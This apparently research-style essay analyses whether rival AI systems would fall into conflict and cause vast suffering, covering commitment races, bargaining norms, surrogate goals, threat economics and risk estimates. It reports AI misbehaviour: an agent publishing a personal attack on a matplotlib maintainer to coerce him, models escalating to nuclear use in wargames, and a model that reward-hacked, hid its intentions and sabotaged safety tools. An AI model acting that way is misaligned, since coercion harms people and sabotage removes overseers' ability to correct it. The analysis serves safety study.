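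Goldstein thinks AI makes such shifts in power likely, because AI systems can improve suddenly and can help improve themselves. Gradual shifts are less dangerous, since rational parties can often adjust their bargains to them. He is concerned with war between AI and humans, who would fall behind as AI improved. Between AI systems, power shifts only if one improves faster than another. But a company three months behind a rival whose research has just become ten times faster would face much the same problem as A. Some agreements would themselves cause a shift. If the dispute is about whether an AI may improve itself, any concession to that AI makes it stronger in the next dispute.

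A attacks because it correctly predicts what B will do, so greater intelligence or more information wouldn't solve the problem. A better commitment device could. B could change its own program so that it will hand over the 60 units next year, and let A verify the change. A joint successor of the kind Carl Shulman proposed could also enforce the deal. But both solutions face Dafoe's objections that inspection may be unreliable and that the technology may arrive too late.

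### The race to commit first

Commitment can cause conflict as well as prevent it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version with the following payoffs, with A's first in each pair:

| | B swerves | B dares |
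|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A dares | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If A expects B to swerve, it should dare, and if it expects B to dare, it should swerve. The players could settle into either pattern, with one daring and the other swerving. In another equilibrium, each dares one time in six, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Daring and swerving then both earn an average of 2.67, and the players crash with a probability of 1/36, or about 2.8%, even though they know everything about the game and make no errors.

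A player can win by committing to dare before the other has decided, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other. If both do this, they crash. The advantage of committing first creates a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does.

Greater intelligence could make the race to commit more dangerous, because an AI that predicts its rival will yield to a firm commitment has a reason to commit immediately. Being able to inspect a rival's code might not help, because the rival may commit while the AI is still reading, so the AI may prefer to commit without looking. More flexible commitments would be safer. For example, A could commit to demanding 60 units unless B has already done the same, in which case A would accept 50. But this works only if A foresees the clash before it commits and B's commitment is compatible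 with A's.

Similar AI systems may have another way to avoid conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes an argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. In Chicken, A would then compare a payoff of 3 if both swerve with −9 if both dare, and swerve. This could prevent many fights between copies of one model if they accept the reasoning, but it offers little help to systems from rival developers that reason differently.

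### Disagreement about what is fair

A and B can also clash because they have different ideas of a fair settlement. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, A can use at most 60 of them, B can use them all, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Game theorists have proposed several ways to find a fair split:

- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains. This gives 50 units each, since 50 × 50 is larger than the product of any other split.
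- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. A gets 37.5 units, which is 62.5% of 60, and B gets 62.5 units, which is 62.5% of 100.

If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands total 112.5 units. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that this can happen even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent. Neither side has made a mistake, so intelligence alone may not lead them to agree.

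In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) call this problem normative disagreement. It arises in asymmetric bargaining problems, such as the one where A can use fewer units than B, but not when agents share a goal or in simple dilemmas where everyone can tell which action is cooperative. They show in several simulated environments that learning agents with rigid norms struggle to agree, and that agents do better if they can adapt to other norms.

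An AI that adapts too readily to a rival's standard of fairness is easy to exploit, because the rival can pretend to believe in whichever standard suits it. One defence is to accept an unfair offer only some of the time. Suppose A considers an equal split fair and B demands 60 of 100 units. If A agrees with 80% probability, B expects only 48 units, less than the 50 it could have had, so it gains nothing by pretending. But if B sincerely thinks it deserves 60 and refuses to take less, negotiations fail 20% of the time. If A accepted with 90% probability, negotiations would fail less often, but B would expect 54 units and could gain by pretending.

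The remaining cause is a preference for conflict. Fearon's puzzle assumes that neither side enjoys fighting. Spite can rule out every settlement, and an AI that loves gambling might turn down every guaranteed share. More intelligence would make such systems better at getting what they want, but developers would have to change those preferences during training.

### Replacing a fight with a milder one

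AI systems that can't always agree might at least try to make disagreement less destructive, but this can leave them both worse off. Suppose a crash in Chicken gives A and B a payoff of −2 each instead of −9, and everything else stays the same. Daring is now less risky, so in the new equilibrium each player dares 40% of the time instead of one time in six. They crash 16% of the time, and their average payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.2.

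The safe Pareto improvements that DiGiovanni wants AI systems to use avoid this by changing the whole game without changing anyone's reasons for playing it one way or another. Sauerberg and Oesterheld halve every payoff in their example and add 2.5:

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| A dares | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |

Every payoff is at least as high as before. The appeal of daring relative to swerving is unchanged, so the players should still dare one time in six. Their average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83. Both players can accept the change without agreeing on who would have won the original game.

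The improvement is possible because B has a third option, to concede, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose this by itself, because swerving is always better for it. The procedure works as follows:

1. A and B commit to the new rules, and then each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper.
2. If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A pays it 3. They end up with 5 and 3.
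3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. Each gets −2 on average.
4. The other two results also have B concede, with payments from A that produce the payoffs in the table.

The chance of a real crash falls from 2.8% to 5/12 of that, or about 1.2%. This reduction is useful, but far smaller than the thousandfold reduction needed to call the risk negligible.

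The method also wouldn't work if B couldn't concede, because every peaceful outcome would already share out the maximum total of 6, and the players couldn't improve the crash without changing their incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players can get around this by selling an outside party a contract whose value depends on the result, somewhat like insurance. Improvements then exist in nearly every game except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Two AI systems that controlled most of the world's resources might struggle to find an outsider who could afford the contract.

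In another version, the parties build the improvement into their own programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can renegotiate. The programs compute the outcome of their ordinary strategies, and if it is a fight, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. Each program must still be able to check that the other will also switch.

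### Experiments on sharing and threats

Researchers can't yet test how superintelligent systems bargain, but they have run many experiments with language models. Hammond and colleagues reviewed the early results in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In one benchmark, GovSim, 15 models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse only 54% of the time. Hammond and colleagues count such a collapse as conflict because their definition includes any outcome that could have been better for everyone, but depleting a shared resource is very different from going to war.

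*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in every possible pairing on four social dilemmas, games in which selfish choices leave the group worse off. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, but a player always gets 1 more by being selfish, whatever the other does. When the models played a game only once, they all consistently made the selfish choice.

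The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation rational. The models could play repeatedly with the same partner, see a new partner's history, let a mediator choose for them, or sign contracts with payments attached. Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation based on repeated play declined sharply when partners kept changing. Cooperation under these mechanisms increased when the researchers simulated a population in which successful strategies spread.

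These results seem to support the optimists as much as the pessimists. In game theory, selfishness is the best strategy in a single prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't show that the models bargain badly. They cooperated once they had a good enough reason. But the experiment supplied contracts that nobody could break, and much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems will have such contracts.

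Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested surrogate goals, a kind of safe Pareto improvement that redirects threats to something harmless, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the model's user. In one, a fraudulent company says it will spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an advertisement. In the harmless version, the company threatens to burn its own money. They wanted the model to treat both threats the same, so that the company would lose nothing by switching to the harmless one.

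The researchers sampled each scenario 20 times. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning (further training on examples) or a three-step method in which the model detects a harmless threat, translates it into the corresponding normal threat and responds to that in a fresh conversation. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The experiment shows that developers can implement the idea at least roughly, but the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in 2024, and nobody tested whether a real opponent would switch threats.

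In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to change the instructions to stop this. A model that gives in this way might avoid some conflicts, but it would also reward anyone who made threats.

### Experiments on military crises

Hammond and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options.

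More recently, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The results, as a share of each model's games, were:

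| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because of a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war in one game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

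The AI models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minor concession to complete surrender, even when they were losing. This is the most relevant result for the bargaining model. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models' announcements matched their actions about 70% of the time on average, which would make it hard for a rival to rely on what they said.

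The design may have encouraged this, because every game produced a winner and a model that was behind at a deadline had little to lose by escalating. The models may also have treated the crisis as a game or a story in which nobody would die.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of questions but no opponents. Eight models recommended a course of action in 151 scenarios, which the researchers varied to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Almost all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses.

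When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts, so the models may not have a settled tendency towards war or peace. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

All these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and even further behind systems that could fight over a solar system. Overfishing a lake looks like incompetence, which may disappear as models become more capable. The refusal to concede is harder to interpret. Payne suggests that training may have left the models unable to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Better training could correct an inability to give in, but protecting a reputation is a real strategic consideration that could persist in far more capable systems.

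The experiments therefore seem most informative about the early period, when AI systems might advise governments or act for them without reliable ways to make binding agreements. They provide little evidence about systems that can verify each other's programs. They also don't provide a probability of war, because researchers deliberately choose tense scenarios.

### How small failure rates add up

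*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that the outbreak of war is partly random. If rivals could see exactly what would lead to war, they could change their offers to avoid it, so the wars that still happen must depend on something they couldn't see. It is therefore natural to give each dispute a small probability of ending in conflict.

The earlier calculation for 1,000 disputes then extends to any number k of independent disputes that each have a probability p of turning into a serious conflict:

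P(at least one conflict) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Failure rate per dispute | 10 disputes | 100 disputes | 10,000 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

When p × k is small, the total risk is roughly p × k, so ten times as many disputes means about ten times the risk. Only disputes that could plausibly lead to a serious war should count towards k, since two AI systems might settle a million minor disagreements for every such dispute.

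Independence is a strong assumption, and it can make the total much too high. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI systems have solved bargaining so well that they never fight, as in the super-cooperation hypothesis, and a 10% chance that they fail in 1% of disputes. The average failure rate is then 0.1%. With 10,000 disputes, the formula gives almost 100%, but the correct answer is about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that bargaining never fails.

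AI systems could also learn from near misses. If the failure rate starts at 1% and halves after each dispute, the total risk stays below 2%. A war could leave one side in control, which would end disputes between them.

Dependence between choices can also raise the risk, because one hostile act may provoke another. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the highest rate of nuclear use was 1.9% per response. At that rate, a model choosing independently on each of 16 turns, about the average length of a game in Payne's tournament, would have a 26% chance of using nuclear weapons at least once. In the tournament, the models used them in 64–86% of their games. The comparison is rough because the scenarios and several of the models differed, but escalation by one side probably made escalation by the other more likely.

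An estimate for serious conflict, given a lasting multipolar outcome, therefore depends mainly on how likely AI systems are to solve the bargaining problem before their first serious dispute, and how likely war is if they don't. Someone who is 95% confident that they will solve it in time and puts the risk of war at 40% otherwise should estimate 0.05 × 40% = 2%. Someone who is only 20% confident and puts the risk at 60% should estimate 0.8 × 60% = 48%. The theory and the experiments seem compatible with anything from about 2% to 50%, a much wider range in relative terms than the 30–80% for a multipolar outcome.

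## Whether conflict would cause vast suffering and not only destruction

If two AI systems that feel nothing wipe out humanity and then each other, the result is extinction, not something worse. Someone could therefore think that AI war is almost certain and still think it has a near-zero probability of causing an outcome worse than extinction.

Conflict could cause suffering if one side threatens to inflict it, wants its enemies to suffer, or uses minds that suffer in its war effort.

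### Threats against what a rival values

An AI system that wants something from a rival can threaten whatever the rival cares about. If the rival is a paperclip maximiser, the obvious threat is to destroy paperclips, which causes no suffering. The system has a reason to threaten suffering only if its rival cares about sentient beings.

Suppose A demands something worth 10 units from B and thinks there is a 30% chance that B will comply. A has committed to carrying out its threat if B refuses, and would lose 2 units by doing so.

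- A's expected gain is 0.3 × 10 = 3.
- A's expected cost is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

A gains from the threat on average, so A makes it, even though A has to carry it out 70% of the time. In general, if the target complies with probability p, A gains on average when p × 10 > (1 − p) × 2, or when p is above one in six. If A lost only 0.1 units by carrying out the threat, a 1% chance of compliance would be enough, and threats made at those odds would end in harm about 99% of the time. Threats are therefore especially dangerous when the threatener loses little by carrying them out, because it makes sense to try them on targets who hardly ever give in.

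The calculation leaves out retaliation. If B would respond to a carried-out threat by destroying 5 units of A's property, A's expected loss would rise to 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, and the threat would no longer be worth making. The calculation also assumes that A can commit itself to carrying out the threat. Once B has refused, A would lose 2 units by carrying it out and gain nothing. Without a binding commitment, A might therefore back down, and B might expect it to.

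An AI has already harmed someone on a small scale to get its way. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent whose code was rejected by a maintainer of the software library matplotlib. The agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. This was far less severe than tormenting hostages, and the target was a person rather than another AI, but it shows that AI agents can already use coercion.

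### Targets that never comply

If A knows that B never gives in, A can only lose 2 units by making the threat, so it has no reason to make it. But convincing A is difficult. Suppose that a B without a firm policy would comply 60% of the time. A should still make the threat unless it is more than about 72% sure that B's policy is firm. At 72%, the overall chance of compliance is 0.28 × 60%, or about one in six, and A breaks even. B can't make A that sure by announcing its policy, since a B that would give in also has reason to make the same announcement. Refusing earlier threats would be better evidence, but each refusal risks the harm that B wants to prevent.

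A policy of refusing to comply with threats can lead to more of them being carried out if few potential threateners know about it. For example, B might face 100 potential threateners with A's payoffs. If B complies 30% of the time, all 100 make threats and about 70 carry them out. If B never complies and 95 of them know this, only the other five make threats and carry them out. But if only 20 know, the other 80 make threats and carry them out, which is more than the 70 when B sometimes complied.

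In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann also worries that a policy making threats less profitable gives threateners a reason to punish whoever adopts it, to discourage others from doing the same. The punishment would fall on what the target really cares about. He doesn't consider this decisive, and thinks a firm commitment never to give in might still be valuable.

### Deflecting threats to something harmless

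Surrogate goals change what is threatened without preventing the threats. In Baumann's example, Alice, who cares most about staying alive, adopts an extra goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice gives in as often as before, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he only makes a sphere. If 90% of A's threats were about spheres instead of suffering, the chance of real harm per threat would fall from 70% to 7%.

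For the sphere to attract threats, Bob has to believe that Alice cares about it. Baumann thinks this may be easier for AI systems, which might run faithful simulations of each other or have the surrogate goal from the start. Bob also needs a reason to choose the sphere. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if an agent cares equally about both goals, the threatener has no preference between them and might still pick the harmful one. The agent could deal with this by being slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats.

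Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains that private information causes another problem, because the parties usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. Suppose Alice assumes that Bob would lose 2 units whether he committed a murder or made a sphere, but platinum has become scarce and he would lose 4 by making the sphere. With the earlier numbers, Bob expects to gain 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 units by threatening to make the sphere and 3 − 1.4 = 1.6 by threatening murder, so he will threaten murder.

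In experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, the three-step method changed models' decisions about burning money when no threat was involved by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models. But each threat had an obvious harmless equivalent, and the model could only give in or refuse. The researchers expect more difficulty when the target can take countermeasures or the threat also affects a third party.

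Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a company that forbids its AI to change values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Few people are working on such problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that a lack of staff is holding back its research on safe Pareto improvements. If AI systems adopt surrogate goals widely, a tenfold reduction in the risk from threats seems plausible to me, but a thousandfold reduction would require almost every threatener to target the surrogate goals instead of the original ones.

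### Spite and vengefulness from training

None of these safeguards would stop a system that wants its rival to suffer. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, study when evolution would favour preferences like this. In a version of their main example with illustrative numbers, two systems each choose how much to produce, and each one's payoff is:

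own output × (30 − own output − rival's output)

A selfish system cares only about its own payoff. A spiteful one also counts each unit its rival loses as a third of a unit gained. If each system can see what the other wants, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B is selfish | B is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| A is selfish | 100, 100 | 81, 108 |
| A is spiteful | 108, 81 | 84, 84 |

Two selfish systems produce 10 each. A spiteful system produces more to hurt its rival, and a selfish rival, expecting this, cuts its output to 9, which leaves the spiteful system better off. Spite is therefore the better choice whatever the other system is like, although both would do better if neither were spiteful. But the advantage depends on the rival noticing the spite. If it went on producing 10, the spiteful system would earn only about 97.

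DiGiovanni and colleagues found that evolution selects for spite in games like this one less reliably than earlier researchers had concluded. If systems can also commit to a fixed output and complex reasoning carries even a tiny penalty, selection in a single game favours a fixed output without spite. Spite returned in simulations where systems played two different games and incurred a large enough penalty for each separate rule they used, because one general preference then carried a smaller penalty than a rule for each game. Where one game involved strong harm to the rival and the other a weak benefit, spite evolved even if only about a tenth of the games were harmful. Where harms and benefits were equally strong and equally common, the systems became altruistic.

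The penalty in these simulations was 100 to 200 times the amount deducted for complex reasoning, which DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge might look unrealistic. A general-purpose AI resembles their multi-game case because it has to use one set of dispositions for many tasks. But developers, unlike evolution, can choose what to reward. A few bad cases might also not show up in averages. In a related model, Cheikbossian and Peña, in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, found that a population's preferences can split into different types instead of settling on one.

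The spite in these models is also quite mild. A system that wants its rival to earn less has no particular reason to want anyone to suffer. For example, a system acting out of spite towards a paperclip maximiser would try to reduce the number of paperclips.

Language models can become malicious more directly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models to write insecure code and then asked them about other subjects. As many as 50% of the answers were misaligned, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The training material doesn't have to be harmful. One study listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in music and architecture, after which 15.9% of its answers were misaligned. In another, GPT-4.1 learned to cheat at harmless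 tasks such as writing poetry, and then wrote fantasies about dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them. If so, training a model to do one bad thing may select a character that does other bad things too.

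The effect also occurs outside artificial training data. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental Anthropic model trained on real coding environments began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools.

Prevention and repair have had mixed results. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with extra initial training on text about well-behaved AI misbehaved less at first, but still turned malicious after narrow training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated their own misalignment at 0.04 on average before the harmful training, 0.53 after it and 0.19 after corrective training. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model passed its misalignment to another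 through lists of numbers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. More encouragingly, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk and their colleagues found that they could reduce harmful side effects of training by explicitly asking for the bad behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards.

These findings make it harder to argue that AI systems will be indifferent by default, but they are weaker evidence about conflict. Most of the malice was verbal and aimed at users, and a sadistic AI wouldn't need a war to hurt anyone. Vengefulness is more closely connected to conflict, because a vengeful system might harm nobody in peacetime and then punish a defeated enemy for years. DiGiovanni notes that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, and that an AI might pick up vengeful tendencies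 from human data. If so, the punishment would serve no strategic purpose, and a settlement might not end it.

### Suffering as a by-product of war

A war effort might need enormous amounts of thinking, for tasks such as designing weapons and planning campaigns, and the most efficient way to get it might be to run minds that can suffer. DiGiovanni compares such digital workers to slaves, whose owners mostly tolerated their suffering instead of seeking it. How bad this would be depends on how hard it is to design capable workers that don't suffer. Even an indifferent AI may do so if it is easy, but a system fighting for survival has little reason to make the extra effort.

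Trying to avoid conflict could also cause suffering, even if no war occurred. DiGiovanni suggests that a civilisation might simulate the evolution of life elsewhere to predict what other intelligent civilisations are like and avoid harmful encounters with them. A simulation detailed enough to be useful might contain generations of animals that starve or are eaten by predators.

An estimate for AI conflict should count only the suffering that conflict adds. If an AI economy would run 10 trillion suffering workers in peacetime and 12 trillion during a war, to use invented figures, the war would be responsible for 2 trillion of them. War could also reduce the total, since the data centres that run these workers are obvious targets. Suffering as a by-product therefore seems to me a stronger reason to worry about indifferent AI in general than about conflict, unless competition is what keeps AI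 systems from spending the time or resources to design happier workers.

### Whether the victims can suffer, and whether anyone knows it

It is much harder for a conflict to cause suffering on a cosmic scale without digital minds that can suffer. The possibility of such minds is still controversial, so sceptics about conflict can reasonably assign it a fairly low probability.

For a threat to work, the target must also think that the victims might suffer. If B thinks there is a 20% chance that A's simulations are conscious, A can threaten to run five times as many, and the harm B expects is the same as if it were sure that the original number were conscious. So A might not have to work out what makes a simulation conscious before making a threat, especially if B prefers to be cautious. If the simulations are in fact unconscious, A could carry out what looks like an atrocity without anyone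 suffering.

An AI system can cause suffering as a by-product without believing that its workers are conscious. It is more likely to mistreat them if it doesn't know they are conscious or has never considered the question. Better knowledge about digital minds would therefore make this kind of suffering less likely, but it could make some threats more credible.

### Cheaper threats and limits on scale

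Even against a rival that cares about people, suffering may not be the most effective threat. In Baumann's example of an AI that has learned human preferences, the threatener kills people rather than tormenting them. Killing is usually quick, whereas torment takes resources for as long as it lasts. Suppose system A is threatening system B, and could use the same resources to destroy 100 happy minds or run ten suffering ones. If B gives a suffering mind and a happy one equal weight, the threat of destruction is ten times as strong as the threat of torment. If B gives suffering 20 times the weight, the threat of torment is twice as strong as the threat of destruction. AI systems that care mainly about preventing suffering may therefore be most exposed to threats of it.

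The size of the dispute also limits the harm. With a 30% chance of compliance, a threat to get 10 units is worth making only if carrying it out uses less than 3 / 0.7, or about 4.3 units. A system that reasons this way wouldn't commit a galaxy's resources to winning an asteroid belt, but in a dispute over 100,000 stars it could commit the resources of up to 43,000 stars. At the 10^25 minds per star that Sotala and Gloor cite, those resources would be enough for 4.3 × 10^29 victims.

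For the suffering to be vast, the harm would still have to last. Other powers might intervene, the victims' defenders might destroy the computers to end the suffering, and A might find a way out of a commitment that no longer benefits it. These possibilities make brief or small atrocities more likely than vast ones, but a commitment strong enough to make the threat credible might also keep A from stopping.

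### Whether partly successful alignment raises the risk

The LessWrong commenter who thought blackmail likely among 10–100 AIs assumed that at least one of them was aligned. If so, partly successful alignment could make threats of suffering more likely by giving ruthless AIs a target.

In a simple model, each AI independently has the same chance of caring about sentient beings, and is ruthless otherwise. A threat of suffering requires at least one AI of each kind, so the risk could first rise and then fall as that chance increases.

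| Chance that each AI cares | Both kinds exist among 2 AIs | Both kinds exist among 10 AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 18% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 18% | 65% |
| 99% | 2% | 10% |

Further progress can therefore help or hurt, depending on the starting level. Going from 1% to 10% makes the dangerous mixture much more likely, while going from 90% to 99% makes it much less likely. If all developers use similar methods and succeed or fail together, mixtures are rarer at every level. The table also doesn't account for differences in power. One ruthless AI facing nine that care would be badly outmatched, and one caring AI among nine ruthless ones might have too little power to be worth threatening.

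Humans already care about each other, and whoever controls resources is a possible target, so the vulnerability predates any AI that cares about people. Alignment matters here because it keeps people's values in control of resources that others want, whereas without any alignment, humans might have nothing left to hand over.

DiGiovanni worries about near misses, and also that alignment work could help malevolent people control powerful AI. But he also thinks unaligned systems may be especially willing to start conflicts that cause large-scale suffering. It is therefore plausible that partial alignment raises the risk in a world with a few caring AIs among many ruthless ones, but this doesn't show that alignment work is harmful overall.

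Developers might reduce the danger by designing an AI's goals so that no small error could turn a system that wants people to flourish into one that wants them to suffer. Baumann discusses an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI assigns a value of 1 to one excellent outcome, −1 to another and 0 to everything else. If a bug reverses the sign, the AI pursues the second outcome, which is also excellent. A rival making the worst possible threat against this AI would also have to threaten to bring about the second outcome. However, the AI would value a hell and an empty universe equally, so it would have no reason to prevent one rather than the other.

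Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a surrogate goal as another protection against reversal, but objected that it would be unstable. An AI that came to care about platinum spheres would have a reason to protect them with yet another surrogate goal. Baumann replies that the AI could also value keeping its new goals. Either design would mainly prevent near misses, which can happen without a rival. Both would probably affect the risk from conflict less than surrogate goals that work as intended.

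### A range for this step

The disagreements about threats are enough to allow very different estimates. The figures in this table are illustrative, and each assumes that a serious conflict has begun and that the conditions in the rows above it are met.

| | Sceptical view | Pessimistic view |
|---|---|---|
| Someone threatens to cause suffering | 5% | 50% |
| They carry it out against real victims instead of a surrogate | 10% | 70% |
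| The victims can suffer | 20% | 80% |
| The suffering is vast | 5% | 50% |
| All four | 0.005% | 14% |

Spite, vengefulness and by-products add to both totals, though probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion. The probability that a serious conflict causes vast suffering could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.01% to 20%. The top of that range is 2,000 times the bottom, while the same ratio is 25 for the probability of a serious conflict and less than three for the probability of a lasting multipolar outcome.

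## Why the estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Two people can disagree fairly modestly about each of the four conditions and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of thousands, because the disagreements multiply. The two sets of inputs below are invented for illustration. Each probability is the chance that a condition holds if all the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Higher set | Lower set | Ratio | Gap left if both sides agreed on this condition |
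|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several AI systems hold comparable power | 90% | 30% | 3 | 2,250-fold |
| They fall into serious conflict | 30% | 2% | 15 | 450-fold |
| The conflict produces suffering | 30% | 1% | 30 | 225-fold |
| The suffering is vast | 50% | 10% | 5 | 1,350-fold |
| All four | 4.05% | 0.0006% | 6,750 | |

The higher result is about 1 in 25 and the lower about 1 in 167,000, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 30. The higher result falls within the 0.1–10% range in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, and the lower one is far below that range.

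On a logarithmic scale, disagreement about whether conflict produces suffering accounts for 39% of the gap, and disagreement about whether conflict happens accounts for 31%. The scale of the suffering accounts for 18%, and the balance of power for 12%. Evidence about how close AI companies are to each other is probably the easiest to collect, but it bears on the balance of power, which contributes least to the gap. If the estimates agreed on whether conflict produces suffering and on what scale, the gap would shrink to 45-fold.

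Agreeing on a condition's probability would narrow the gap by the same factor whichever side is right, but which side is right greatly affects the estimates themselves. If both sides settled on 30% for the third condition, the lower estimate would rise to 0.018%. If they settled on 1%, the higher estimate would fall to 0.135%.

Forecasters also disagree widely about much better-studied AI risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, a 167-fold difference.

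### Conditions that go together

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI systems will be reckless. Reckless systems have a 60% chance of going to war, and their wars have a 50% chance of causing vast suffering. For other systems, the figures are 2% and 1%.

- The overall chance of war is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%.
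- Someone who averages the chance of vast suffering without thinking about which systems fight gets 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 1% = 5.9%. Multiplying this by 7.8% gives about 0.46%.
- The correct total is 0.1 × 60% × 50% + 0.9 × 2% × 1%, or about 3.0%.

The chance of vast suffering given a war is about 39%, because most of the wars involve reckless systems. Leaving this out gives 5.9%, which is less than a sixth of the correct figure.

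The links can also lower the risk. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that the largest civilisations tend to be the most peaceful. If so, a forecaster who estimated the chance of war from all multipolar futures, but the scale of the suffering from only the largest civilisations, would overestimate the risk.

### Long chains and vivid stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 1.6%. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

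Yudkowsky thinks such estimates usually go wrong because people don't update their probabilities for the later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones happening. Trump's early wins were evidence that Silver had misjudged the whole race, so they should have raised the probabilities of the later stages. Someone who gives AI war a 2% chance should likewise imagine being surprised by one and ask what else they had probably misjudged about AI systems.

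People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 90%, but someone who won't go above 90% for any step gets about 35%. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

In the lower set, the last two conditions have a combined probability of 0.1%. Dividing this part of the question into four steps about threats gave a sceptical estimate of 0.005%, which is 20 times lower. Part of the difference is justified, because wars can cause suffering without threats. But a sceptic could easily choose four such numbers without noticing how small their product is.

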